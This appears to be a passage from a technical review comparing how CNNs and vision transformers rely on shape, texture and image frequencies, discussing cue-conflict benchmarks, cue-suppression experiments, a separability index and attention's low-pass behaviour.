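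Training can also raise shape bias without any paintings. The usual procedure cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. Such a crop often contains only part of an object's outline but preserves its texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the random crops with central ones and raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. With larger random crops, colour distortion, blur and noise, it reached 48.7%, and stronger distortions and longer training raised it to 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

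Blur and noise damage fine detail, so their effect fits premise 2, which links texture to high frequencies. But colour distortion leaves much of the fine detail in place, and on its own it helped about as much as blur (25.8% for colour distortion and 25.2% for blur).

The training objective, the task a network learns to perform, had a smaller effect. A ResNet-50 trained to detect how far a picture had been rotated scored 32.3%, while one trained to name objects scored 21.9%. SimCLR, which trains a network to match differently altered copies of the same picture, gave 37.0%. Training on labels with the same alterations gave 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the objective.

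To test the role of convolution directly, Hermann and colleagues also compared a standard ResNet-50 with an identically trained version that replaced each convolution with attention over a 7 × 7 neighbourhood. The attention network scored 20.2% and the standard one 23.2%, so attention alone does not create a preference for shape. The experiment did not test whether attention across the whole image, as in a ViT, would.

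A network that classifies an image by texture may still retain information about its shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of ResNet-50's final block. On images whose shape and texture came from different categories, it identified the shape category 66.2% of the time and the texture category 80.9% of the time.

### How ViTs scored

In the first comparisons, ViTs relied more on shape than CNNs did. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) tested four ViTs and a ResNet-50, all trained on a larger version of ImageNet and then on the standard one, and found a higher shape bias in the ViTs. Further training on distorted images increased shape bias in both architectures.

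Tuli and colleagues also noted that the score excludes answers that match neither cue, so it leaves out most of a model's mistakes. When they compared which wrong category each model predicted, the ResNet's mistakes were more like people's than the ViTs' were.

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) used DeiT, a family of ViTs that can be trained on standard ImageNet alone. DeiT-S had a higher shape bias than ResNet-50, which is about the same size. But DeiT's usual training includes heavy augmentation (random alterations to the training images), and Hermann and colleagues had shown that some kinds of augmentation raise shape bias on their own.

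The comparison is closer when both models are trained on Stylized-ImageNet. DeiT-S then scored 93% and ResNet-50 81%, and Naseer and colleagues used no augmentation in this experiment. This is some of the better evidence for a difference between the architectures, but the training still differed. Geirhos and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary ImageNet, which may have left it with some preference for texture. Training on Stylized-ImageNet also left DeiT-S with an accuracy of only 52.5% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

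In a larger survey, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and found a higher shape bias in ViTs than in most standard CNNs. They also tested five ResNet-50s after adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial images correctly. Shape bias rose with the strength of this training, and the most strongly trained versions scored above nearly all the other models.

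The gap between architectures also shrinks when models are trained with CLIP, a method that matches images with their captions. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared ViTs with ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, and found a clear ViT advantage after ordinary training on labels but only a marginal one after CLIP training. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) likewise found a marked shape bias in CLIP models built on CNNs, though the bias weakened after further training on ImageNet.

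### Whether the score measures preference

All these results use the same kind of image and nearly the same formula. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that both are unreliable. Its first objection is that style transfer defines shape and texture by a network's internal features and may not separate them as a person would.

To test the separation, they measured which classes were easy or hard for a range of CNNs and ViTs, first on the stylised images and then on plain silhouettes and edge drawings. If style transfer isolated shape, classes that are easy to identify from silhouettes should also be easy to identify from stylised shapes. Accuracy on stylised shapes followed accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. Accuracy on stylised textures was also related to accuracy on the shape drawings, which suggests that the textures also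 contain some shape information. For example, a bottle texture made from a picture of many bottles can contain many bottle outlines.

Style transfer also gives no control over how much of each cue survives. An elephant texture can make a keyboard's shape unrecognisable. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in the old images, they identified the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues had warned that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. People's near-total preference for shape may therefore be partly due to textures they could not recognise.

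The background also affects shape bias, because style transfer spreads texture across the whole picture. When *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture around the object, shape bias went up, although the shapes were unchanged.

Another of Kim and colleagues' objections concerns the formula. Suppose one model identifies the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2%, while another identifies the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%. Their scores are

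$$\frac{8}{8+2}=0.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{80}{80+20}=0.8.$$

The first model recognises neither cue on 90% of the images, and the second always recognises one of them, but they get the same score. The score can also rise while a model gets worse at recognising shape. If a model's shape answers fall from 20% to 15% and its texture answers fall from 60% to 15%, its shape bias doubles from 0.25 to 0.50.

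The restricted list of answers can also hide a network's first choice. If a network ranks rabbit first and cat second, the test records "cat", because rabbit is not one of the 16 categories, and may credit the network with recognising a cat's shape. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the CNNs in Kim and colleagues' experiments named the shape on an average of 4% of the old images and the texture on 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%.

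This affects some models' ratios less than those averages suggest. ResNet-50's shape bias is 0.22 with the restricted list and 0.18 or 0.19 with the full one (two of the paper's tables differ). The network still favours texture on these images with the full list, but the full list also shows how rarely it recognises either cue.

### A benchmark that shows one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which has 20 classes of 300 images each. People recognise ten of the classes, such as clock and hourglass, mainly by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, mainly by texture.

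Each shape image is made by isolating the object, blurring its interior to suppress the texture, and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. Each texture image consists of rearranged patches cut from inside the object, away from its outline. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. The shape images are line drawings, which are rich in high frequencies, so a high shape score on this test does not imply reliance on the low band.

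The measure uses the rank of the correct class among all the network's answers. If $r_i$ is that rank for image $i$, then the sensitivity to a cue over $N$ images is

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

Kim and colleagues calculate shape sensitivity $S$ and texture sensitivity $T$ separately, each as the average of 1 divided by the rank the model gives the correct class. If the correct class ranks first, second and fourth on three shape images, $S=(1+0.5+0.25)/3\approx0.58$. They define shape preference as $S/(S+T)$ and texture preference as $T/(S+T)$. Because these ratios don't show how well a model recognises either cue, they also report the sensitivities.

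This benchmark measures "preference" by comparing how well a model recognises shapes alone with how well it recognises textures alone. No image sets the two cues against each other. This avoids the problems of style transfer, but it does not show which cue the model would follow in a conflict. A model could recognise both equally well and still always follow one of them when the two disagree.

### What the new benchmark found

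ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on Kim and colleagues' test, though the sensitivities in their tables work out to 0.50. A value near 0.5 means that ResNet-50 is about as good with line drawings as with texture patches. Kim and colleagues note that this agrees with Burgert and colleagues' tests, which weaken one cue at a time in ordinary photographs.

The table gives some of the individual results. The shape preferences follow from the two sensitivities.

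| Model | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Inception v3 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, newer training (C1) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| ViT-S | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Swin-S | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
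| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| CMT-S | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| CMT-B | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer. CMT combines attention with convolutions. Both have higher shape sensitivity than the plain ViTs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the way these designs build up from local detail to the whole image. CMT has the highest shape sensitivity of any model in the table, which is evidence against the idea that convolution pushes a network towards texture.

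Comparing the ResNets with the ViTs is riskier because the transformers were trained with augmentations that blend images or mask parts of them, while the standard CNNs saw only random crops. Kim and colleagues therefore compare models only within a family. But they also tested eight ResNet-50s trained with newer methods that include similar augmentations. These had shape sensitivities of roughly 0.74 to 0.85, compared with 0.72 and 0.75 for the two plain ViTs. This suggests that much of the difference between an ordinary ResNet-50 and a ViT could come from training. It does not show that CNNs are better at shape, because the training methods do not match exactly.

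The old and new tests gave the most different results for adversarial training. Across 12 ResNet-50s, it significantly raised shape preference on the old images but had no significant effect on the new ones ($p=0.489$). One of the most strongly trained networks had a shape bias of 0.74 on the old test, compared with 0.22 for the standard ResNet-50, but it was worse at recognising line drawings, with a shape sensitivity of 0.43 compared with 0.56.

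Kim and colleagues treat this as support for their benchmark, because they had predicted that adversarial training would not affect preference. Their reasoning is partly circular, since Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 results suggested that it does. Both findings could also be true, because an adversarially trained network may recognise each cue less well when it appears alone and still follow shape when the two conflict.

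### The choice of classes

The new benchmark depends on classes with one especially distinctive cue. Kim and colleagues chose them partly because ordinary CNNs could recognise them, which reduces the problem of networks failing on unfamiliar kinds of image. When they also tried ambiguous classes, for which neither cue stands out, none of the four kinds of training meant to encourage shape preference still increased it significantly. Adversarial training, which they had expected to have no effect, now had a significant one ($p=0.006$).

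They take this as a reason to use distinctive classes, which reasonably avoids textures that nobody can identify. But the results may not apply to the many objects in ordinary photographs that are less distinctive than an hourglass or a strawberry. The shape and texture scores also come from different classes, so a network that is better at clocks than at strawberries will appear to prefer shape. A preference of 0.50 means equal scores on these two sets of pictures, which may not be equally difficult.

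### What remains of premise 1

Premise 1 has reasonable support as a claim about preference in one common case. When style transfer puts shape and texture in conflict, a standard ResNet-50 usually classifies by texture, and ViTs tend to do so less. The choice of answer list does not account for these results. Attackers often use this kind of ResNet-50 as their surrogate.

The evidence is much weaker for CNNs in general. Changing only the training can raise a ResNet-50's score on the old cue-conflict test from 22% to 81%, a larger change than most reported differences between architectures. ViTs also show no general advantage with shape when cues don't conflict. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested models on objects drawn as broken contours without texture. Among models trained only on standard ImageNet, CNNs averaged 32.5% and ViTs 31.2%, not a significant difference.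 *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the recent ViTs it tested use shape to separate objects from their backgrounds, but this supports only the part of the premise about ViTs.

Both a surrogate's architecture and its training matter for the transfer gap. If reliance on texture causes the gap, perturbations from a ResNet-50 trained to rely on shape should transfer better to ViTs than those from a standard ResNet-50, even though both are CNNs.

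## Tests that remove texture or shape

A network that follows texture in a cue conflict may not need texture to recognise an ordinary photograph. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each class. Elephant skin gives "elephant" 3 points and a cat's outline gives "cat" 2, so the network calls a cat with elephant skin an elephant. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the fur gives 3 points to "cat" but also 3 to "dog", because dogs have fur too. The outline adds 2 for "cat", which wins by 5 to 3. If you smooth away the fur, "cat" still wins by 2 to 0. If you scramble the outline, "cat" and "dog" tie, so the network needs shape to classify this photograph even though it follows texture when the two conflict.

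Suppression tests measure reliance. They weaken one cue in ordinary photographs and compare accuracy before and after:

$$\text{relative accuracy}=\frac{\text{accuracy with the cue suppressed}}{\text{accuracy on the original images}}.$$

A network that gets 90% of the originals right and 72% of the smoothed versions has a relative accuracy of 0.8, meaning it keeps 80% of its accuracy. If premise 1 is a claim about reliance, it implies that CNNs should lose more accuracy than ViTs when texture is removed and less when shape is removed.

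### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues ran this kind of test on 20 people and 12 models. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories, and mostly chose those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Each photograph had five versions: the original, a grey copy, a copy put through the bilateral filter to suppress texture, and two copies cut into a grid with the pieces shuffled. The 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts global shape, because its pieces are about 75 pixels wide and can hold a whole head or wheel. The 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupts local shape by cutting through the contours of parts.

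Participants saw each photograph once, in one of its five versions, for a fifth of a second. They then picked one of the 16 category names or "not clear". Geirhos and colleagues had used icons instead of names in their cue-conflict experiment. Burgert and colleagues point out that those icons were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape.

The table shows the percentage of their accuracy that people and models kept in each condition. "Newer training" means 600 passes through the data instead of 100, plus augmentations that blend photographs, paste part of one into another or erase rectangles.

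| Viewer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
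| EfficientNet V2 | 92.6 | 42.3 | 89.7 | 95.7 |
| MobileNet V3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvMixer | 92.0 | 43.7 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. They suggest that the apparent preference for texture in cue-conflict tests may also have been reliance on local shape, because style transfer copies contours and parts of silhouettes along with the texture.

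The pattern also held across all of ImageNet, where shuffling on the 6 × 6 grid did more damage than the bilateral filter in 88% of the 1,000 classes. The exceptions included zebras, stone walls and guacamole. The losses were larger here, with the network keeping an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. The 80% figure is therefore partly due to easy photographs and broad categories.

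The scoring rule affected the numbers too. A model's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues counted the model's top answer instead, the standard ResNet-50's local-shape score rose from 27.6 to 36.1 and ConvNeXt V2's from 64.7 to 74.8. (The supplement prints the figures for people and several models as plain accuracies rather than ratios. This does not affect the order of the cues within a model.)

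### Training, architecture and the seams between patches

Newer training raised ResNet-50's score with local shape removed from 27.6 to 61.8, close to the plain ViT's 63.6. Burgert and colleagues take this as evidence that training can greatly reduce reliance on local shape, and that transformers don't inherently rely more on shape than CNNs do.

The two architectures look more alike in the comparison with the plain ViT than in the rest of the table. DeiT and Swin kept over 70%, more than any CNN, but they also had about three times as many parameters as ResNet-50. Newer training did not help every CNN. EfficientNet was trained on additional data with strong augmentation but kept only 24%. Burgert and colleagues accept that architecture or size may still matter, and say that nobody has yet separated the effect of either from that of training.

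Some newer augmentations also resemble the test. Training on photographs with erased or pasted-in rectangles partly prepares a network for shuffled patches, so some of its improvement may not involve shape.

Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied these seams onto the original photographs without moving the content. On an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 6.9% with full shuffling. ConvNeXt V2 kept 91.1% and 34.7%, so the seams cannot explain most of the loss for either model at this grid size. But on a 4 × 4 grid, the ResNet-50 with newer training kept 87.0% and 83.7%, so the seams alone caused most of its loss. The control did not include a ViT, so some of the transformers' advantage on shuffled images might come from being less affected by the seams.

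### A common scale for damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise a larger objection in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. A drop in accuracy depends on how much a model needs a cue and on how much useful information the filter destroys. If shuffling destroys more of that information than smoothing does, every model will appear to rely on shape.

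Burgert and colleagues checked whether each filter changes what it is meant to change, but their measures do not capture how much harder the object becomes to identify. Jiang and colleagues give the example of moving a photograph five pixels sideways. Its shape scores fall sharply because the edges no longer line up with those in the original, but the object is as recognisable as before.

Their solution, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), estimates how much a filter blurs the distinctions between categories. It first describes each image using fixed calculations rather than a trained network. They shrink the image to 128 × 128 pixels and analyse it whole, in quarters and in sixteenths, for a total of 21 regions. In each region and colour channel, they apply a three-level 2D wavelet packet decomposition, which produces $4^3=64$ bands. They replace each coefficient $c$ with $\log(1+|c|)$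 and join the results into one list of more than 147,000 numbers.

Jiang and colleagues next find the combinations of these numbers that distinguish the 16 categories. They put all the features on the same scale, using only the clean images. They then use principal component analysis to compress each list to at most 512 numbers that capture most of the variation. Linear discriminant analysis finds directions along which the category averages are far apart compared with the spread inside each category. With 16 categories, there are at most 15 such directions. They then freeze the calculation and apply it to every filtered image.

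Each image is now a point $\mathbf{z}_i^c$, where $i$ is the image and $c$ is the condition, such as a particular strength of blur. If category $k$ has $n_k$ images with average position $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k^c$, and the average over all images is $\boldsymbol{\mu}^c$, then the scatter between and within categories is

$$S_B^c=\sum_k n_k\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_k^c-\boldsymbol{\mu}^c\|^2,\qquad S_W^c=\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}\|\mathbf{z}_i^c-\boldsymbol{\mu}_k^c\|^2.$$

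The separability of the categories is the ratio of the two, and the SDI is the share of it that the filter removes:

$$J_c=\frac{S_B^c}{S_W^c+\varepsilon},\qquad \mathrm{SDI}_c=1-\frac{J_c}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, unrelated to the limit on a perturbation.

For example, suppose that along one direction, two clean cat images lie at 1 and 3, and two clean bottle images at 7 and 9. The category averages are 2 and 8 and the overall average is 5, so $S_B=2\cdot 3^2+2\cdot 3^2=36$. Every image is 1 away from its category average, so $S_W=4$ and $J_{\text{clean}}=9$. After blurring, the cat images lie at 2 and 4 and the bottle images at 6 and 8. $S_W$ is still 4, but $S_B$ drops to 16 and $J$ to 4. The SDI is $1-4/9\approx0.56$, so the blur has removed about 56% of the separability.

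### Blur against distortion

Jiang and colleagues built a set of 800 photographs by the same method as Burgert and colleagues, but changed the filters. They suppressed texture with a Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which shifts the points of a grid and bends the picture smoothly between them. They chose distortion over shuffling because shuffling creates seams and mixes pieces of the object with the background.

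Jiang and colleagues applied the blur and distortion filters at many strengths and plotted each model's relative accuracy against the SDI. All five CNNs (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, Inception v3 and MobileNet v4) kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion at similar SDI values. They conclude that, with these filters, CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

The SDI cannot take all the credit for reversing the earlier result. Jiang and colleagues also tested one setting of each filter without matching the damage, and the standard comparison already favoured texture:

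| Model | Accuracy kept under blur (%) | Accuracy kept under distortion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1 | 72.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4 | 74.5 |
| EfficientNet | 75.5 | 72.7 |
| Inception v3 | 66.5 | 70.0 |
| MobileNet v4 | 71.0 | 72.1 |
| Swin-B | 79.5 | 84.2 |
| BEiT v2 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| DeiT III | 93.5 | 85.3 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| ViT, CLIP | 85.2 | 85.9 |

Four of the five CNNs lost more from blur before any matching, while EfficientNet did so only after matching on the SDI. Finding out what the matching itself changes would require putting patch shuffling and the bilateral filter on the SDI scale.

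The choice of filter matters because a blur also removes fine contours, as Burgert and colleagues found. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, distortion lowered gradient correlation to 0.015, compared with 0.567 for the blur, but mostly by moving the edges. Distortion bends a wheel's spokes but leaves them visible, whereas a blur may erase them. If CNNs rely on local shape, as Burgert and colleagues argue, a blur could hurt them more than distortion for that reason alone. Distortion also lowered both texture measures by almost a fifth, so it doesn't test shape alone.

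The five-pixel shift helps to reveal a weakness in the SDI itself. The index's features record the strength of each wavelet at a particular place, so moving an edge changes them even if the object stays recognisable. Jiang and colleagues do not give the SDI of the shifted photograph in their main text. If the index exaggerates the damage from movement, a distortion that moves edges removes less information than a blur with the same SDI, and CNNs would keep more accuracy under it whatever they relied on. But the index could also exaggerate the damage from blur, because 63 of its 64 bands lie above the lowest one. It is hard to say which error is larger.

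Overfitting is another concern because Jiang and colleagues use the same 800 clean images to find the category directions and to calculate $J_{\text{clean}}$. With 512 numbers per image, a linear fit would explain about 512/799, or 64%, of the variation in random labels. The clean categories therefore look more separate than they are, and any change to the images can raise the SDI by moving them away from the positions the analysis fitted. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but changing the measure does not by itself fix a problem with the features or the fit. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the filters, models, photographs and feature space they tested.

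The two experiments' results differ less than their conclusions do. In Burgert and colleagues' own table, seven of the eight CNNs kept less accuracy without texture than without global shape. Their case for shape depends on the 6 × 6 shuffle, which breaks up local contours. Distortion leaves most of those contours connected and mainly disturbs their arrangement, so in this respect it is closer to the 3 × 3 shuffle. Both papers therefore support the view that CNNs need global shape slightly less than they need the detail that smoothing removes, but neither shows how much of that detail is texture and how much is fine contour.

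### ViTs keep more accuracy under both filters

Architectures can be compared without the SDI because every model sees the same filtered photographs. At the single settings in the table above, the five CNNs kept an average of 68.3% under blur and 72.3% under distortion, while the five ViTs kept 83.6% and 84.2%. Across the full range of strengths, the ViTs did better at most levels of blur, and their lead grew as the blur got stronger. The two groups performed similarly under mild distortion, but the CNNs fell behind when it was severe.

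Training may explain part of this lead as well. The plain ViT kept 73.1% under blur, less than EfficientNet's 75.5%. The ViTs that scored best under blur had more elaborate training, and the CLIP model had learned from 400 million captioned images.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the models' internal features also held up better, using the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains detailed brain scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. For each model, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the response at each point of a person's visual cortex from the model's features for the same photograph. They then kept the formula fixed, gave the model a blurred or distorted version of a photograph, and compared the prediction with the person's response to the original. Their score was the squared correlation between predicted and measured responses, divided by the highest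 value that the noise in the scans would allow.

Blur and distortion both made predictions worse for both architectures, but less so for the ViTs. The ViTs' features evidently change less whether the filter weakens texture or shape, at least in the respects that matter for predicting brain responses. The experiment used only one strength of each filter, so it cannot show which cue matters more to either architecture.

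A test with very different images found no advantage for a ViT. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes perturbations that destroy the texture of small CIFAR-10 images but leave part of the edges. If ViTs rely on shape, a ViT should keep more of its accuracy on these images than a second CNN does. Instead, the ViT kept a smaller share of its original accuracy than the CNN, by 0.08 to 0.11, at all but the weakest perturbations. However, because the perturbations came from a CNN, other CNNs may classify such images more accurately for reasons unrelated to shape.

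### Recognising the arrangement of parts

Suppression tests cannot show whether a model recognises global shape or merely works without it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, by Doshi and colleagues, tests this ability directly with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step, generated both pictures at once by combining its predictions for the two arrangements at each step. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, a model cannot use the pieces' textures to tell the animals apart.

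A model scores only if it recognises both pictures in a pair. For $N$ pairs, the configural shape score is

$$\mathrm{CSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\big].$$

There are 72 pairs and nine kinds of animal, so a random guess has a 1 in 81 chance of being right, or about 1.2%. BagNets, which use only small patches of an image, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. This suggests that networks cannot get the answer from the joins between pieces.

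ResNet-50 scored 16.7% (12 pairs) and a ViT-B/16 trained on labels scored 23.6% (17 pairs), a small difference. A ViT-B/16 trained with SigLIP, which matches images with text much as CLIP does, scored 77.8%, and DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels, scored 61.1%. Changing how a ViT was trained therefore made a far larger difference than replacing a ResNet with a ViT. But no CNN was among the top scorers, so attention may still be important for making use of that training.

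Doshi and colleagues tested this by limiting which patches could exchange information. In DINOv2, the score fell sharply when each patch in a middle layer could exchange information only with its nearest neighbours, but hardly changed when it could do so only with distant patches. The ordinary ViT depended less on distant patches. Self-attention lets a model combine information from the whole image, but ordinary training on labels seems to leave much of that ability unused.

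Adversarial training and training on stylised images both raise shape bias in cue conflicts, but they had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network can therefore rely less on texture without getting better at recognising how parts fit together.

The pictures are paintings of nine animals, all generated by one diffusion model, so the scores may not carry over to photographs. The scores also measure how well a model can use global arrangement rather than how much it relies on it. A model with a high score might still classify most photographs by texture, but one that recognises only 17 of the 72 pairs probably does not depend much on global arrangement.

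### Premise 1 as a claim about reliance

These tests contradict the half of premise 1 that concerns ViTs. If ViTs relied on shape more than CNNs do, suppressing shape should hurt them more, but it generally hurt them less in both suppression experiments.

CNNs rely slightly more than ViTs on texture, or on the fine contours that smoothing also removes. This can be measured by subtracting the accuracy a model keeps without texture from the accuracy it keeps without shape, so that a higher number means a greater relative need for texture. The average difference is 4.0 percentage points for CNNs and 0.6 for ViTs in Jiang and colleagues' unmatched results, and 3.9 and 1.2 in Burgert and colleagues' results with global shape suppressed. But individual CNNs in Jiang and colleagues' experiment range from −2.8 to 10.1 and ViTs from −8.2 to 5.3, so architecture is a poor predictor of a single model's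 score. With local shape suppressed instead, the difference is negative for every model in Burgert and colleagues' table, which means that all of them needed local shape more than texture.

The most consistent difference is that ViTs, especially those trained with newer methods, lose less accuracy than CNNs when either texture or shape is weakened. If the same stability protects ViTs against small perturbations, attacks crafted on CNNs could transfer poorly to them even if both kinds of model relied on the same cues.

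## Why convolution and attention might favour different frequencies

The tests so far measured how well CNNs and ViTs recognised altered photographs, but other researchers have looked for a cause inside the networks. They propose that self-attention smooths away high-frequency variation, that convolution strengthens it, and that small sliding filters lead a network to learn high-frequency features that an attacker can exploit. If these mechanisms are strong enough, a CNN's gradients should contain more high-frequency energy than a ViT's, regardless of how the two were trained. Premise 3 would then have an architectural cause.

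### Attention as repeated averaging

The weighted averages that self-attention computes vary less from patch to patch than the values that go into them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, turned this observation into a theorem. (This is not the group that wrote *Season*.)

They look at one channel at a time, so $z$ contains one number for each of the $n$ patches. The constant part, $\mathcal{DC}[z]$, replaces every number with the average of all $n$. Everything else, $\mathcal{HC}[z]=z-\mathcal{DC}[z]$, counts as high-frequency. An operation $f$ is a low-pass filter if, for every $z$,

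$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\|\mathcal{HC}[f^t(z)]\|_2}{\|\mathcal{DC}[f^t(z)]\|_2}=0,$$

where $f^t$ means applying $f$ to its own output $t$ times. The theorem is that multiplying by an attention matrix $A$ is always a low-pass filter, whatever queries and keys produced the matrix.

Two patches are enough to see why. Suppose each gives itself a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

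If the patches start with the values 10 and 0, the first layer turns them into 7 and 3, the second into 5.8 and 4.2, and the third into 5.32 and 4.68. The average stays at 5, but each layer multiplies the difference by 0.4, so after three layers it has shrunk from 10 to 0.64, or 6.4% of its original size.

The general proof works the same way. The weights in each row sum to one, so a constant signal passes through unchanged. Because all the weights are also positive, a result called the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that every other pattern dies out under repetition. (There is a harmless exception to "every $z$". If the two patches start at 1 and −1, their average is zero, so the ratio never falls, although the difference still shrinks.)

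A real ViT computes a new attention matrix in each layer. Wang and colleagues show that the product of several attention matrices also has positive weights and rows that sum to one, so it is a low-pass filter too. But their definition of a low-pass filter concerns applying the product repeatedly, and a network applies it only once. How much twelve layers smooth the input depends on the weights. If each of the two patches gave itself a weight of 0.99, each layer would keep 98% of the difference between them, and 78% would remain after twelve layers.

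### Skip connections and feed-forward layers

A transformer layer also has a skip connection, which adds the layer's input to the averages. In the two-patch example, 10 and 0 become 17 and 3, so the average doubles and the difference grows by a factor of 1.4. Relative to the average, the difference therefore shrinks to 0.7 of its previous size with each layer. After three layers, 0.343 of this relative difference is left, over five times as much as without the skip connection.

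Wang and colleagues calculated a limit on how much variation between patches can survive one attention step:

$$\|\mathcal{HC}[\mathrm{SA}(X)]\|_F\le\sqrt{\frac{ne^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\|W_V\|_2\,\|\mathcal{HC}[X]\|_F.$$

Here $X$ contains all the channels, $\alpha$ is the size of the largest attention score before the softmax, and $\|W_V\|_2$ is the most that the value weights can stretch a vector. The square root is never below 1, so the formula guarantees a loss of variation between patches only when the value weights are small. The limit is also loose. If all the scores are equal, every patch receives the same average and no variation remains, yet the formula allows all of it to remain when $\|W_V\|_2=1$.

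Adding a skip connection raises the limit above 1, so the limit no longer guarantees any loss. The feed-forward network that follows can raise it further. Wang and colleagues still conclude that high frequencies are inevitably diluted, because the skip connection and feed-forward network strengthen the constant and varying parts alike.

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) dispute this in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*. The layer multiplies the averages by learned value and projection weights before adding them to the input. If a single number $h$ stands for those weights in the two-patch example, each layer multiplies the average by $1+h$ and the difference by $1+0.4h$. With $h=1$, the patches become more alike, as above. With $h=-0.5$, the average halves while the difference shrinks only to 0.8 of its size, so the difference grows by a factor of 1.6 per layer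 relative to the average. The attention matrix is the same in both cases, and training determines $h$.

Their analysis simplifies the transformer by repeating the same attention matrix and weights in every layer and leaving out normalisation and feed-forward networks. When they measured real models, patches became more alike with depth in four ImageNet transformers but less alike in a small ViT trained on CIFAR images. Smoothing therefore seems common in trained ImageNet ViTs but not inevitable. *ParaFormer* (2025), a paper on transformers for graph data, still describes self-attention as a low-pass filter, but adds that image and text transformers are relatively immune to excessive smoothing because their representations are low-frequency anyway.

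### Frequencies measured inside trained networks

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, took the Fourier transform of the features after each layer and measured the ratio of the highest-frequency component's strength to that of the constant component. In a ViT trained on ImageNet, attention layers almost always lowered this ratio, though the earliest ones raised it. Feed-forward layers raised it. Two other transformers, Swin and PiT, showed broadly the same pattern, while the convolutions in a ResNet raised the ratio.

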